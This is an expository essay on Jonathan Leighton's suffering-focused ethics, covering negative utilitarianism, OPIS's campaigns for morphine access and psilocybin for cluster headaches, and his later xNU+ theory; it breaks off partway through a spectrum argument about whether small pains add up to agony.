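# Jonathan Leighton's "The Battle for Compassion" and the ethics behind OPIS

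## The 2011 book and the debate it entered

Jonathan Leighton is a writer and campaigner based in Switzerland who argues that preventing intense suffering, in people or animals, should be humanity's highest ethical priority. He first made the case in *The Battle for Compassion: Ethics in an Apathetic Universe*, a 260-page book for general readers that Algora Publishing released in September 2011. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*, he took a degree in biochemical sciences at Harvard in 1988 and a doctorate in biochemistry at Basel in 1995. He then worked in marketing at the fragrance company Givaudan and for Geneva communications agencies, where his clients included the Gates Foundation. He has worked independently since 2007, and in 2016 he founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) to campaign for this priority.

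### Classical and negative utilitarianism

Leighton's book is part of an old debate among utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for well-being. Classical utilitarians think we should maximise total happiness minus total suffering, so enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. Negative utilitarians think we should instead minimise suffering, and on the strict form of their view, happiness has no weight of its own. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017), writing in the journal *Inquiry*, defines the strict form as the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller sum of negative well-being.

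Suppose a town can pay for either free concerts, which would give each of 1,000 contented residents 1 unit of happiness, or a course of pain treatment, which would spare one patient 300 units of suffering. A classical utilitarian chooses the concerts, because they give a total of 1,000 − 300 = 700, while the treatment gives a total of 0. A negative utilitarian counts only the suffering and chooses the treatment. Someone who counts both but gives suffering double weight still chooses the concerts (1,000 − 600 = 400), while someone who gives it five times the weight chooses the treatment, because the total for the concerts falls below 0 (1,000 − 1,500 = −500).

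The negative view goes back to a few remarks by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another person's pain. He proposed "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" in place of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes the passage at length in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), points out that Popper offered this as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. J. J. C. Smart, in *Negative utilitarianism*, likewise thought that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian. So the theory never quite had a founder, and it got its name in 1958 from a critic,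 J. J. C. Smart's brother, who was trying to show that it was absurd.

Ord goes further and writes that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism, and that the academic debate more or less ended once Popper had replied to that critic. The second claim is too strong, because Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, was still examining possible versions of the theory more than forty years after it was named. He found none of the pleasure-and-pain versions satisfactory as a theory of benevolence, but thought two versions based on people's preferences deserved more study.

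The first claim matters less than it seems to, because one can put suffering first without being a utilitarian. In a general introduction to the field, Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding use "suffering-focused ethics" for all moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, with or without other aims. Some of these views add duties and rights that protect life and autonomy. Others, closer to Popper's, give suffering priority in politics and leave private life freer. In 1979 the Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed an absolute ban on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if it means that someone else dies or suffers unbearably. Knutsson and Vinding also find the priority on suffering in some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics, and cite the eighth-century philosopher Shantideva.

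### What Leighton argued

Leighton built the book around the question "What matters?" In an author's note to his second book, *The Tango of Ethics* (2023), he describes the first book's approach as methodical, combining philosophy with findings from physics, biology and psychology. The "apathetic universe" of the subtitle fits that approach. Nothing in physics indicates that the universe favours one outcome over another, so people have to work out for themselves what deserves priority. According to the publisher's summary, Leighton also asks which forces drive the human species, where they are taking it, and what it would realistically take "to preserve a future worth living in".

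That last phrase matters because a strict negative utilitarian has no principled reason to want the future preserved, and might even welcome its absence. The publisher's summary, however, treats the threats to human existence and the persistence of intense suffering as intertwined problems with similar causes, to be tackled together. Whatever the details of his programme, Leighton cares whether humanity survives.

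Leighton stated his priority most plainly in a film of the same title, which he released in March 2015. In the film's description, *The Battle for Compassion*, published with TRANSCEND Media Service, Leighton (2015) puts the reduction of intense human and animal suffering first among ethical priorities and calls for "compassionate and rational decision-making structures that meet the needs of all". These structures remain a general aim, since the description names no institution or voting rule. GBS Schweiz's *The battle for compassion* (2015) presents the message more broadly, as a call for civilisation to converge on preventing horrible suffering in any sentient being, wherever and whenever it occurs. GBS Schweiz, a Swiss think tank that later became the Effective Altruism Foundation, counted Leighton among its advisers, so it presumably knew his views well but was hardly a neutral judge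 of them.

Leighton made the film, which runs for about 20 minutes, himself on a laptop, with some animation by a studio in Palma. He told Charles Marlow, a Mallorcan website, that few people have time for a 250-page book and that he wanted to bring its main messages to a larger audience with narration, images and music. He singled out the urgency of relieving intense suffering, "including that of animals that are tortured for our benefit", along with practical steps that anyone could take.

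In the 2024 Sentientism podcast episode *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, Leighton recalled that he had written about animal suffering in the 2011 book although he was not yet vegan. He wanted to live by what he had argued, so he later changed his diet after some effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can) asked him about it.

In his short descriptions of the book and film, Leighton asserts that intense suffering should come first but doesn't defend the claim, so the defence has to come from the tradition he was joining. One version is Popper's idea that suffering makes a moral appeal for help. Knutsson and Vinding develop a similar thought by looking at what people call an emergency. People use the word for starvation, violence and agony, but not for a missed chance to give a comfortable person more pleasure, which nobody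 counts as a grave moral failure. Torture also has a victim with a complaint to make, whereas there is no victim when a pleasure never comes about.

A classical utilitarian can accept much of this. Ord himself thinks it perfectly reasonable to hold that relieving suffering is, in many common cases, a more effective use of effort than promoting happiness. On that view, relieving suffering takes priority only because it does more good, and it would lose that priority if the facts changed. Leighton's claim is about ethics as well as effectiveness, so the two views give different answers in cases like the town with its concerts, where the happiness is large enough to outweigh the suffering in a utilitarian's total. They differ most sharply in an example that is more than fifty years older than his book.

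### The painless weapon and the "plus"

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If the ruler doesn't use it, everyone now alive will still die eventually, and will certainly suffer somewhat first. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so on negative utilitarian grounds the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart took it as obvious that doing so would be wicked.

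Smart then argued that, by the same reasoning, killing someone painlessly would benefit them. Even a slightly painful murder might be justified, since a lifetime of toothache and illness usually outweighs "the brief misery of the stiletto". Grief and social disorder count against murder, but a state could manage those with a system of licences. He did not think that Popper's other two principles would help. Tyranny is bad largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and what Smart called the "benevolent world-exploder" would leave no long run in which misery could occur.

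According to Ord, Popper conceded that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but repeated that he had never meant it as one. Knutsson is more combative, arguing that classical utilitarians face cases at least as bad. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. A classical utilitarian must call this right. Knutsson thinks it is more objectionable than the ruler's act, because killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and killing to create extra happiness is not. This is a good reason not to abandon negative utilitarianism for the classical theory because of Smart's example alone, but it doesn't make the ruler's act look right.

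Leighton seems to have responded to this problem by adding to the theory. The evidence is second-hand and comes from a notice that a reader posted on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and artificial intelligence, when the book was new. *'The Battle for Compassion': ethics in a world of accelerating change* reports that Leighton argues for "negative utilitarianism plus", which it explains as negative utilitarianism "that nevertheless values existence". The quotation marks suggest that the label is Leighton's own, although it appears neither in the publisher's summary nor in his description of the film. The idea is consistent with the publisher's phrase about a future worth living in.

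The addition answers Smart because, if existence has value, the ruler who fires the weapon destroys something valuable, and preventing suffering is no longer the only consideration. How well the answer works depends on what kind of value this is. One person who replied to the notice asked whether it meant "a constant utility minus however much pain you feel". If that is taken literally, survival is worth c − S, where c is the value of existence and S is the suffering still to come, and extinction is worth 0. The ruler should then hold back as long as c is greater than S. If the future is terrible enough, S exceeds c and the ruler again has a duty to fire. Leighton could avoid this by making c larger than any possible amount of suffering, but then survival would be the highest priority and preventing suffering would come second.

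If the constant attaches to each life, the view favours creating new people whenever each of them will suffer less than c, which is a strange goal for a negative utilitarian. If it attaches to the survival of humanity as a whole, a ruler could kill all but a few thousand people and keep the full value. A prohibition on killing would avoid both results. Knutsson and Vinding note that many suffering-focused views contain rights and rules of this sort. Such a rule does not require positive value.

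Smart had considered something like the "plus" himself. In a footnote, he wondered whether conscious experience is so remarkable that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of it, but he set the idea aside because "the metaphysics of this feeling are odd". *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) also revises negative utilitarianism to escape the same objection, by replacing pleasure and pain with needs, including a need for autonomy. That need protects people who have plans of their own, and its value seems easier to explain than a value in existence as such.

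Another reply on LessWrong was blunter: "It's not negative utilitarianism if it has any positive values." Against the strict definition this is correct. If existence counts, the right act will sometimes be one that leaves more suffering than an alternative would. But few people on either side of the debate use the term so narrowly. Ord, who rejects negative utilitarianism in every form, lists four forms that he regards as genuine:

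- On absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts.
- On the lexical form, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- On the lexical threshold form, there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh.
- On the weak form, each can outweigh the other, and suffering weighs more.

Three of the four include a positive value, so the complaint is wrong about how the words are ordinarily used. Knutsson and Vinding's label "weak negative" would cover a view that weighs positive and negative value against each other.

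The same commenter added that the view "just doesn't have the normal ones", meaning the normal positive values, and this is the more serious point. The positive value in Ord's list is happiness, or whatever else makes a life go well, whereas the value in the LessWrong summary is existence. Ord asks his readers to picture a joyful utopia, free of suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, until its people have only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. Nobody will suffer or die, so the absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent, and someone who adds only the value of existence has no more reason to object. Knutsson and Vinding discuss an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka that raises a different difficulty. The choice is between creating a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, and creating nothing. The "plus" favours creating that world only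 if it covers bringing people into existence as well as keeping them there.

Leighton may well have valued something richer than bare existence, since "a future worth living in" implies that some futures are not worth living in. He later reworked the position and renamed it xNU+. On the evidence from 2011, the "plus" gives him a reason to condemn Smart's ruler, but it is unclear how strong that reason is.

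### Readers then and since

The reader who posted the LessWrong notice was mainly interested in chapter 13, "Where We're Headed". In it, Leighton discusses at some length the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans transform the world faster than anyone can predict. He also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky several times. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and was an early advocate of the view that such machines could destroy humanity. The notice does not include Leighton's conclusions about either. The same reader added that the book was for a popular audience and did not reflect their own views. One person planned to read it, and another asked whether it had any value apart from mentioning things the forum cared about.

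There is little other evidence of the book's readership. Years later, an Amazon customer who gave *The Tango of Ethics* a favourable review mentioned having had "similar qualms" about how Leighton grounded his ethics in the first book. The film drew warmer reactions, at least locally. After a screening in the Mallorcan village of Deià, one resident told Charles Marlow that every current and future leader should have to watch it.

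The 2011 book appears in some bibliographies of suffering-focused ethics but not others. One general reading list includes it, along with Jamie Mayerfeld's 1996 article on the moral asymmetry of happiness and suffering. Knutsson and Vinding's introduction cites four works by Leighton, the earliest a 2018 report on access to morphine, but not *The Battle for Compassion*.

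## OPIS and its campaigns for pain relief, from 2016

Leighton set up OPIS five years after the book came out, as a non-profit association under Swiss law with its seat in Geneva. He describes it as a "think-and-do tank", meaning it develops policies and campaigns for them. OPIS says that it is tax-exempt as a public-benefit organisation and that private donations pay for its projects. The sums are modest, and OPIS had to raise €10,000 online to finance a national conference in 2019.

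According to its statutes, quoted in *World Governance Approaches to Suffering* (Partners for a Global Management of Suffering, 2024), OPIS exists to promote, worldwide, the prevention of intense suffering in all sentient beings as "our overriding ethical priority". It commits to preventing the intense suffering of as many individuals as its means allow, and holds that equal intensities of suffering matter equally, whatever the species.

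The overriding priority and the concern for animals both come directly from the 2011 book. The rule about equal intensities is consistent with Leighton's short descriptions of the book and film, but more exact than anything in them. The promise to reach as many individuals as possible probably comes more from effective altruism, a movement Leighton says OPIS identifies with.

The clauses don't include the "plus", the value of existence that a reader reported from Leighton's first book. In a 2018 funding proposal, *Relieving extreme physical pain in humans*, Leighton explained that OPIS accepts that happiness has value to those who feel it but sees no ethical urgency in creating it. He wrote that saving lives matters too, because deaths cause suffering to the dying and to others. That reason is no objection to using R. N. Smart's painless weapon, which would kill everyone and leave nobody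 to grieve. OPIS's stated position in 2018 was therefore closer to plain negative utilitarianism than Leighton's own position seems to have been in 2011.

### Why human pain came first

OPIS's first campaigns were for people in pain, though one might have expected from its statutes that it would begin with animals. OPIS calls factory farming, in terms of scale, "the greatest moral catastrophe of our times". It adds that animal suffering is the area with the most potential for reducing harm, and often the one where a given amount of money achieves most.

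Leighton says the agony of extreme pain and the effectiveness of morphine drew OPIS to the subject. The drug is cheap. Leighton calculates that a month's treatment at 100 mg a day costs about $36 at the prices poorer countries pay. Regulation, poor training and fear of addiction are mainly what keep it from patients, and a campaign can try to change all three. OPIS also argues that a "holistic and pragmatic" approach has to include humanity's own suffering.

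These are sensible reasons for working on morphine, but they don't show that morphine should come before animals. Leighton rated the problem's tractability as low, because persuading a government takes skill and luck. He compared the cost of morphine advocacy with that of preventing malaria, but not with that of campaigning against factory farming. Donors may also have influenced the choice. One reader of the proposal wanted to support the opioid work but not the animal work, and Leighton replied that OPIS could earmark gifts and that pain relief was much of its current focus anyway.

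On animals, OPIS has mainly taken positions and joined alliances. It opposes speciesism (the view that animal suffering matters less in itself), has signed the Plant Based Treaty, which promotes a shift to plant-based food, and has worked with the animal equality group PEA. Leighton's 2020 appeal, *Help OPIS Prevent Intense Suffering*, listed an end to factory farming among OPIS's aims, and in its autumn 2024 appeal OPIS (2024) promised to focus "even more" on animals. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering*, describes its record as mostly campaigning for access to medication. OPIS holds that equally intense suffering matters equally, which makes animal suffering the largest problem within its mission, but it has left that problem mostly to others.

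### Morphine

In 2017 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported that at least 61 million people had experienced severe health-related suffering in 2015. From its figures, Leighton estimated that people in low- and middle-income countries endure at least 250 million days of moderate to severe pain every year. This is a lower bound because the commission covered only 20 potentially fatal diseases and left out most chronic pain.

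OPIS took the issue to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, where it ran a side event with International Doctors for Healthier Drug Policies (IDHDP). The event was a panel held alongside the Council's session and had no power to bind any government. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Ending the Agony* (2018) dates it to 14 March 2018. IDHDP's *Morphine as a human right* (2018) lists the speakers, who included an adviser from the World Health Organization (WHO) and a doctor who ran a children's palliative care programme.

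Leighton wrote *Ending the Agony* (2018) as a guide for policymakers. He listed the rules that keep morphine from patients, such as limits on doses and on the number of days a prescription can cover, special forms that are hard to get, and heavy penalties for prescribing mistakes. As a remedy, he pointed to Uganda, where the charity Hospice Africa Uganda trains nurses to prescribe morphine and centrally mixes the powder into a liquid that is of little interest to drug users. He also made a legal argument, citing the UN's special rapporteur on torture, who wrote in 2013 that states which leave patients in needless pain may be violating the ban on torture and ill-treatment.

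In one of the guide's arguments, Leighton wrote that if dying cancer and AIDS patients everywhere already had enough morphine, no reasonable policymaker would take it away because of some associated problems. The argument is persuasive when applied to dying patients. It is weaker for chronic pain because American authorities, as Leighton himself complained later that year, did restrict opioids sharply after years of overprescribing.

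On the risk of addiction, the guide cites research in which 0.43% of patients with no history of drug misuse misused their opioids and 0.05% became dependent. One reader of the funding proposal had found a Cochrane review (a systematic survey of medical trials) in which about 23% of patients taking oral opioids for long-term non-cancer pain stopped because of side effects. Another mentioned opioid abuse in West Africa. Leighton answered that side effects matter less to someone who is dying, and that the West African abuse involved codeine and tramadol, which are less strictly controlled than morphine. Both answers are reasonable for palliative care, which was the campaign's main concern. But OPIS later went beyond its evidence. In *The Initiative to launch Palliative Care in Burkina Faso*, Leighton, Lankoandé and Merriman wanted health workers to learn that addiction "does not occur" when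 oral morphine is used for severe pain, when it would have been accurate to say that it rarely occurs.

Martin Lankoandé, one of Leighton's co-authors, is an anaesthetist who founded Hospice Burkina, the palliative care association of Burkina Faso, in 2017. He wanted to bring all the key people to a national conference, and he turned to OPIS after hearing of its work on morphine. The health ministry had refused to pay for the conference, according to *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso* (Lankoandé, Ouédroago and colleagues, 2021). OPIS raised the money through an appeal, *Stop the Pain in Burkina Faso*, and helped to write the case it put to the ministry and a draft strategy for access to morphine. Lankoandé's past work with the new health minister also helped.

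About 100 people attended the conference in Ouagadougou, the capital, on 2 and 3 December 2019. The day before, some of the organisers visited two cancer patients at home. One, a man named Mamadou, was in agony and died a week later. The minister promised to carry out the conference's recommendations, according to OPIS's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care and pain relief*.

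The pandemic then interrupted the campaign. By August 2021, Lankoandé and colleagues reported that parliament was considering a right to palliative care, two universities were preparing courses, and the ministry had ordered 5 kg of morphine powder. At 100 mg a day, 5 kg would treat about 137 people for a year. Leighton had estimated the need in a country of this size at roughly 2,000 person-years of moderate to severe pain annually, so the order would have covered about 7% of one year's need. The country still had no national strategy, and the campaigners had to keep starting again because health ministers changed often.

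Three years later, little had changed. In *It's a Start!*, Ramsey describes a separate project led by Eric Some, a doctor who trained 33 people in basic palliative care. Dr Some could not get a meeting with the minister at the time, and public hospitals that had morphine could not or would not share it. He concluded that the public sector was not ready and turned to private care. The *APCA Atlas des soins palliatifs en Afrique 2025* (Bastos, Tripodoro and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the continent, places Burkina Faso among the countries where specialised services exist only in certain areas. Burkina Faso is not among the six African countries it lists as having laws on palliative care.

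OPIS calls the collaboration successful because it "led to the launch of a process" towards a national programme. This careful wording seems fair, since the conference produced a ministerial promise and a first order of morphine. Leighton told the conference that the real measure of its success would be how many patients were spared pain, but nobody has reported that number.

The result also bears on the estimate that OPIS had used to justify the work. Leighton supposed that a $50,000 campaign had a 5% chance of persuading a government to give half of 5,000 patients a year access to morphine, for ten years:

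- If the campaign succeeds, it helps 2,500 × 10 = 25,000 patients.
- With a 5% chance of success, the expected number is 1,250.
- The cost is therefore $50,000 ÷ 1,250 = $40 per patient.

The 5% is a guess, and at 1% the cost would be $200. Even $40 is ten times the $4 that Leighton gives for sparing a child a case of malaria, and preventing malaria also saves lives. So morphine is as cost-effective only if sparing one patient untreated cancer pain counts for more than sparing ten children malaria. Leighton thinks it could, since extreme pain may be orders of magnitude worse than moderate pain. The comparison depends heavily on that judgement, which is mainly ethical and draws little on the medical data.

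### Cluster headaches

The second campaign concerns cluster headaches, a rarer condition. An attack causes extreme pain around one eye and usually lasts about an hour. Some patients have eight or more attacks in a day. According to OPIS, about 85% of patients have them in bouts of one to three months, once or twice a year, while the other 15% have a chronic form with little or no break. The standard treatments help many people, but all have limits. For example, sumatriptan injections stop attacks quickly, but doctors usually restrict them to two a day because of possible effects on the heart, and inhaled oxygen doesn't work for everyone.

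Campaigns give different figures for how many people have cluster headaches. OPIS's figure of about 8 million applies the share of people who have them at some point in their lives, roughly 0.1%, to the whole world population. ClusterFree, a newer campaign, counts about 3 million adults who have attacks in a given year, or roughly one adult in 2,000. This leaves out children and anyone whose attacks have stopped for good or not yet begun. The lifetime share is uncertain, and one review's estimate of 0.2–0.3% would raise OPIS's total to between 16 and 24 million.

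For years patients have reported that certain psychedelic drugs, including psilocybin (the active substance in "magic mushrooms"), LSD and DMT, prevent or stop cluster headache attacks, often in doses too low to cause hallucinations. In most countries doctors cannot prescribe these drugs and patients who possess them risk prosecution. In November 2020 OPIS published a policy paper, *Legalising Access to Psilocybin to End the Agony of Cluster Headaches*. Its co-signatories included the philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, the ethicist Brian Earp, the drug researcher David Nutt and several neurologists. Leighton (2020) described its proposals in a medical ethics blog post, *Removing the legal barriers to treating the excruciating pain of cluster headaches*. The paper asked that doctors be allowed to prescribe these drugs for cluster headaches, and that diagnosed patients be free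 to buy, possess or grow small amounts for their own treatment. It presented general decriminalisation as a further option.

The first official success came on 7 June 2024, when Health Canada, the federal health department, allowed a cluster headache patient to use psilocybin under its Special Access Program. OPIS had worked for this with TheraPsil, a Canadian non-profit. Switzerland already allowed doctors to prescribe psychedelics in exceptional cases. In May 2025 OPIS co-authored a case series in *Cephalalgia Reports* on nine patients whom Livia Granata had treated at a pain clinic in Zurich. The series covered psilocybin, LSD and the anaesthetic ketamine. A case series describes what happened to patients in ordinary treatment, with no comparison group, so these nine cases can suggest that a treatment is worth testing but can't show how well it works.

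The Qualia Research Institute, a non-profit that studies consciousness, set up ClusterFree in November 2025 under Alfredo Parra, with Leighton on the advisory board. ClusterFree began with open letters calling for access to treatment, one global and eleven for particular countries. The next month Singer, who had signed the 2020 paper, supported the letters in a newspaper column called *The Best Treatment for the Most Painful Medical Condition Is Illegal*, a title that went beyond the evidence available at the time.

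### Is it the best treatment?

The most favourable evidence comes from patients' own reports. In one study that OPIS cites, more than 70% of those who had tried psilocybin or LSD reported at least moderate protection from attacks, and in 40% of cases the protection was complete. An interim analysis of a DMT survey covered 85 people who had inhaled the drug during an attack. About two-thirds said it removed the pain completely, and more than half said it worked in under 30 seconds.

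In 2020 Leighton wrote that it was "vanishingly improbable" that chance or artefact explained so many independent reports. He is right about chance, but artefact is harder to dismiss, because a bias that affects every report in the same way doesn't shrink as the number of reports grows. Most bouts end on their own within three months, so a patient who takes mushrooms late in a bout may credit them with a recovery that would have happened anyway. People whom a drug has helped are also more likely to stay in the patient groups where researchers recruit volunteers.

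Controlled trials guard against this, and their results are more modest. In the first randomised trial of psilocybin, published in late 2022, patients took three low doses five days apart. Attacks fell by about 30% over three weeks, but the trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. In an extension six months later, another three doses cut attacks by 50%, which was statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the patients came from the same trial, so it is not an independent replication. A small study in which patients knew what they were taking also found fewer attacks. OPIS cites a clinical study of LSD but gives no result. A small trial of BOL-148, a relative of LSD that causes no hallucinations, seemed to show similar benefits. One campaigner said that the existing trials had 10 to 16 patients each and that even these took years to recruit.

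Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a doctor working in Uganda, objected to Singer's column. They pointed out that patients believe in many remedies that later fail, and that placebo effects can be surprisingly strong. Henry Howard wrote, "Trial or it didn't happen". The critics argued that if DMT really ends attacks in seconds, a small trial should easily show it, and they found it suspicious that nobody had run one. They also wanted any trial to compare psychedelics with sumatriptan and similar drugs, because a treatment that beats a placebo isn't necessarily the best one. One critic said the column's title made the campaign look "unserious".

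Parra and his allies replied that the law holds back the research. DMT is in the most restricted class of drugs in the United States, which makes trials slow and expensive, and companies have little reason to fund them because they can't patent it. They added that sumatriptan is chemically related to DMT and acts on some of the same receptors, and that in a sumatriptan trial only 3% of patients on placebo were free of pain after ten minutes. Howard's side objected that this compared the best anecdotes with the average result of a trial.

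The campaigners have the stronger argument about how fast DMT works. An attack lasts at least 15 minutes and usually far longer, so natural recovery is a poor explanation for repeated relief within seconds in the same person. The trials aren't evidence against DMT either, because they tested whether psilocybin prevents attacks, and no trial has yet tested whether DMT stops one. But the critics are right to object to "best" in the title, which is a guess without a comparison against sumatriptan or oxygen. Parra partly conceded this, saying that the exchange had made him think about how to communicate his confidence, that he wanted randomised trials, and that he was not committed to psychedelics as such.

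The policy question is easier than the medical one, because letting a desperate patient try a drug requires less evidence than putting it on the market. One critic, who wanted proper trials before any legal sale, admitted that he would probably obtain DMT illegally for a family member who was convinced that it worked. The drugs carry some risk of psychosis, probably small at low doses, which patients may reasonably accept for a chance of relief. OPIS made this narrower request in November 2026, in a submission to an expert panel of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. It asked for compassionate medical access to controlled drugs, with timely decisions and permission for patients to take them at home. It wanted eligibility to depend mainly on whether a patient's suffering persists despite existing treatments.

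## The theory restated in 2023 as xNU+

By the time OPIS made that request, Leighton had set out the ethics behind it at length. He published *The Tango of Ethics: Intuition, Rationality and the Prevention of Suffering* in 2023 and later condensed its argument into a journal article, *Pragmatically reframing ethics*. In both he defends a position he calls xNU+.

"NU" stands for negative utilitarianism. OPIS says on its website that the "U" is utilitarian only in the narrow sense of seeking the best results, without adding happiness and suffering into one total, and that the "N" means a focus on suffering. The "x" means that extreme or intense suffering takes priority over pinpricks and the occasional headache. In the article, Leighton also uses the "x" to limit aggregation (adding up experiences across people or moments), because he denies that any number of trivial pains could matter as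 much as one case of agony. The "+" stands for recognising that people need happy, meaningful lives and will hold on to some moral intuitions, such as the one against causing harm.

Leighton avoids words like "ought", "right" and "wrong", preferring to ask which situations are worse than others and how urgently they need to change. That makes xNU+ more a ranking of outcomes than a list of duties. But a ranking can be as implausible as a duty, so the standard counterexamples still apply.

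### The two levels and the "+"

The tango of the title is between two points of view. A detached, rational agent wants to prevent unbearable suffering, no matter whose it is, while a human being wants to live, thrive and find meaning. Leighton accepts both but puts them on different levels and doesn't weigh one against the other. On the Sentientism podcast he gave the example of a barren planet in a distant solar system. People may want to fill it with life, but nothing about the planet makes that necessary.

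Leighton's reasons for including the "+" are mostly practical. In the article he says that the framework must respect these human needs if it is to be "viable and acceptable". OPIS adds that people need room to thrive in order to help others effectively. In *From Ethics to Action*, the final chapter of the 2023 book, Leighton points out that thwarted intuitions are themselves a form of suffering and can lead to conflict, which causes far worse suffering.

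A reader described the "negative utilitarianism plus" of 2011 as valuing existence, but Leighton now denies that prolonging existence is inherently urgent, except where failing to do so causes suffering. He uses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term "existence bias" for people's readiness to do almost anything to go on existing. The 2023 book rests on the firm commitment that "existence does not justify extreme suffering".

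So the "+" is now a concession to human nature and no longer a value in itself, but the concession is larger than the practical reasons would justify. Leighton writes that any viable system of decision-making has to respect people's strong intuitions even if this leads to more extreme suffering. Someone who respected those intuitions only to reduce suffering would stop when doing so increased it.

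In R. N. Smart's example of a ruler with a painless weapon, everyone dies at once. Nobody is left to feel frustrated or to find the framework unacceptable, so the practical reasons give the ruler no cause to hold back. The only remaining objection comes from the part of the "+" that Leighton likens to a "deontological safeguard", meaning a rule against causing harm that holds whatever the results. This rule is a more reliable basis for condemning the ruler than the value that the 2011 theory placed on existence. But it rests on intuition, and Leighton dismisses other strong intuitions about survival as bias without giving a clear test for which ones to keep.

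The "+" also protects humans much more than animals. Leighton says that we are less bound by such constraints with animals and can aim more directly at preventing their suffering, including by preventing the birth of animals who would suffer intensely. He thinks something like rights for animals might reduce extreme suffering in the long run, but that is a strategic reason for granting them. The weaker protection for animals fits awkwardly with OPIS's opposition to speciesism, since the "+" firmly protects the wish to go on living mainly in humans.

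### Urgency

Leighton's main argument for putting suffering first starts from the claim that things matter only to beings that can feel. He defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that someone undergoes involuntarily and wants to be rid of, so a need for change is part of suffering itself. Neither a contented person who lacks bliss nor a person who was never born has such a need. Leighton concludes that a lack of happiness doesn't need to be remedied in the way that suffering does.

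Under this definition, someone who craves joy and can't get it is suffering, and so is someone who feels left out because others have it. The argument therefore includes happiness that would relieve this suffering, but excludes extra happiness for people who are already content and the creation of new happy people.

This describes suffering convincingly, but it is less clear that only urgency matters. Leighton claims that ethics is ultimately about suffering alone, but he counts a thing as mattering only if it urgently needs to change, which makes the claim close to true by definition. A classical utilitarian can agree that nobody in Ord's utopia of muzak and potatoes is desperate for anything and still think the utopia was better before it lost its joys.

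Leighton suspects that this reaction comes from "Darwinian minds" that evolved to reproduce and expand. He may be right, but evolution also gave us our horror of pain, so the same explanation would count against both intuitions. The argument is also limited because even a toothache has some urgency. Urgency alone therefore can't show that agony is beyond comparison with lesser pains, and the "x" needs a separate defence.

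### Cancelling out, and whose suffering it is

Leighton also argues that happiness in one place can't cancel extreme suffering in another. He accepts that a person's happiness can dull pain they feel at the same moment, or make a hard life easier to bear. But a stranger's happiness does neither, because the sufferer does not feel it. Vinding makes a related point in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022), complaining that people who talk of pleasure "outweighing" suffering rarely explain what the word means or what justifies it.

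Utilitarians can explain what they mean by "offsetting" suffering. The essay *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* gives the example of someone who forgets a friend's birthday, which causes 10 units of sadness, and then writes a thoughtful card that brings 10 units of happiness. The sadness still happened, and "offsetting" it means only that things turned out all right overall. Both sides can agree that nothing undoes the suffering, but they disagree about whether an outcome that contains it can still be worth having.

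People's judgements about this differ. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Magnus Vinding cites a small, informal survey from 2015 in which about 45% of the 99 respondents said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

Leighton's argument from personal identity is more ambitious. In daily life we each assume that we are a single, continuous person, separate from everyone else. Leighton thinks this is an illusion, as Buddhist traditions and the philosopher Derek Parfit have held. If so, we have no deep reason to care more about our own future agony than about anyone else's, and a rational agent would want to prevent all of it. On this view, extreme suffering is intolerable in itself, not just for the individual who experiences it.

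This is a good argument for impartiality, but it doesn't give suffering priority over happiness. If another person's agony counts as mine, so does their joy. The argument may even support letting one person's happiness outweigh another's suffering. In a discussion under *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a 2021 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, one commenter observed that most ethicists let pleasure outweigh pain within a single life, but many of them object to harming one person for another's greater benefit. If we are all one person, as open individualism holds, then every trade takes place within one life, and torturing one person for the bliss of others looks more like accepting a painful operation. But if there are only separate moments of experience, as empty individualism holds, then even a sacrifice for my own future imposes suffering on someone else.

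Leighton described the two on the podcast as "two ways of looking at the same issue", but only the picture of separate moments gives him a reason to reject trading agony for bliss.

### Do small pains add up to agony?

The "x" depends on Leighton's view of aggregation. He calls suffering unbearable when it is so extreme that the person would, at that moment, prefer to end their life. He argues that no number of people with much milder suffering can equal it, because agony arises only when enough distress signals fire together in one brain. Similarly, climbing many small hills doesn't cause the altitude sickness that one Himalayan trek might.

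The analogy shows that many mild pains never produce an experience of agony, which nobody disputes. It doesn't show that they can't be as *bad* as agony, taken together. The spectrum argument is meant to show that they can. Bentham's Bulldog puts numbers on it:

- One headache of 100,000 units is as painful as torture.
- Five headaches of 99,999 units each are worse than that one, since each is almost as bad and there are five times as many.
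- Twenty-five headaches of 99,998 units are worse again.
- After 99,900 such steps the headaches are down to 100 units, which is mild, and there are 5<sup>99,900</sup> of them, a number with about 70,000 digits.

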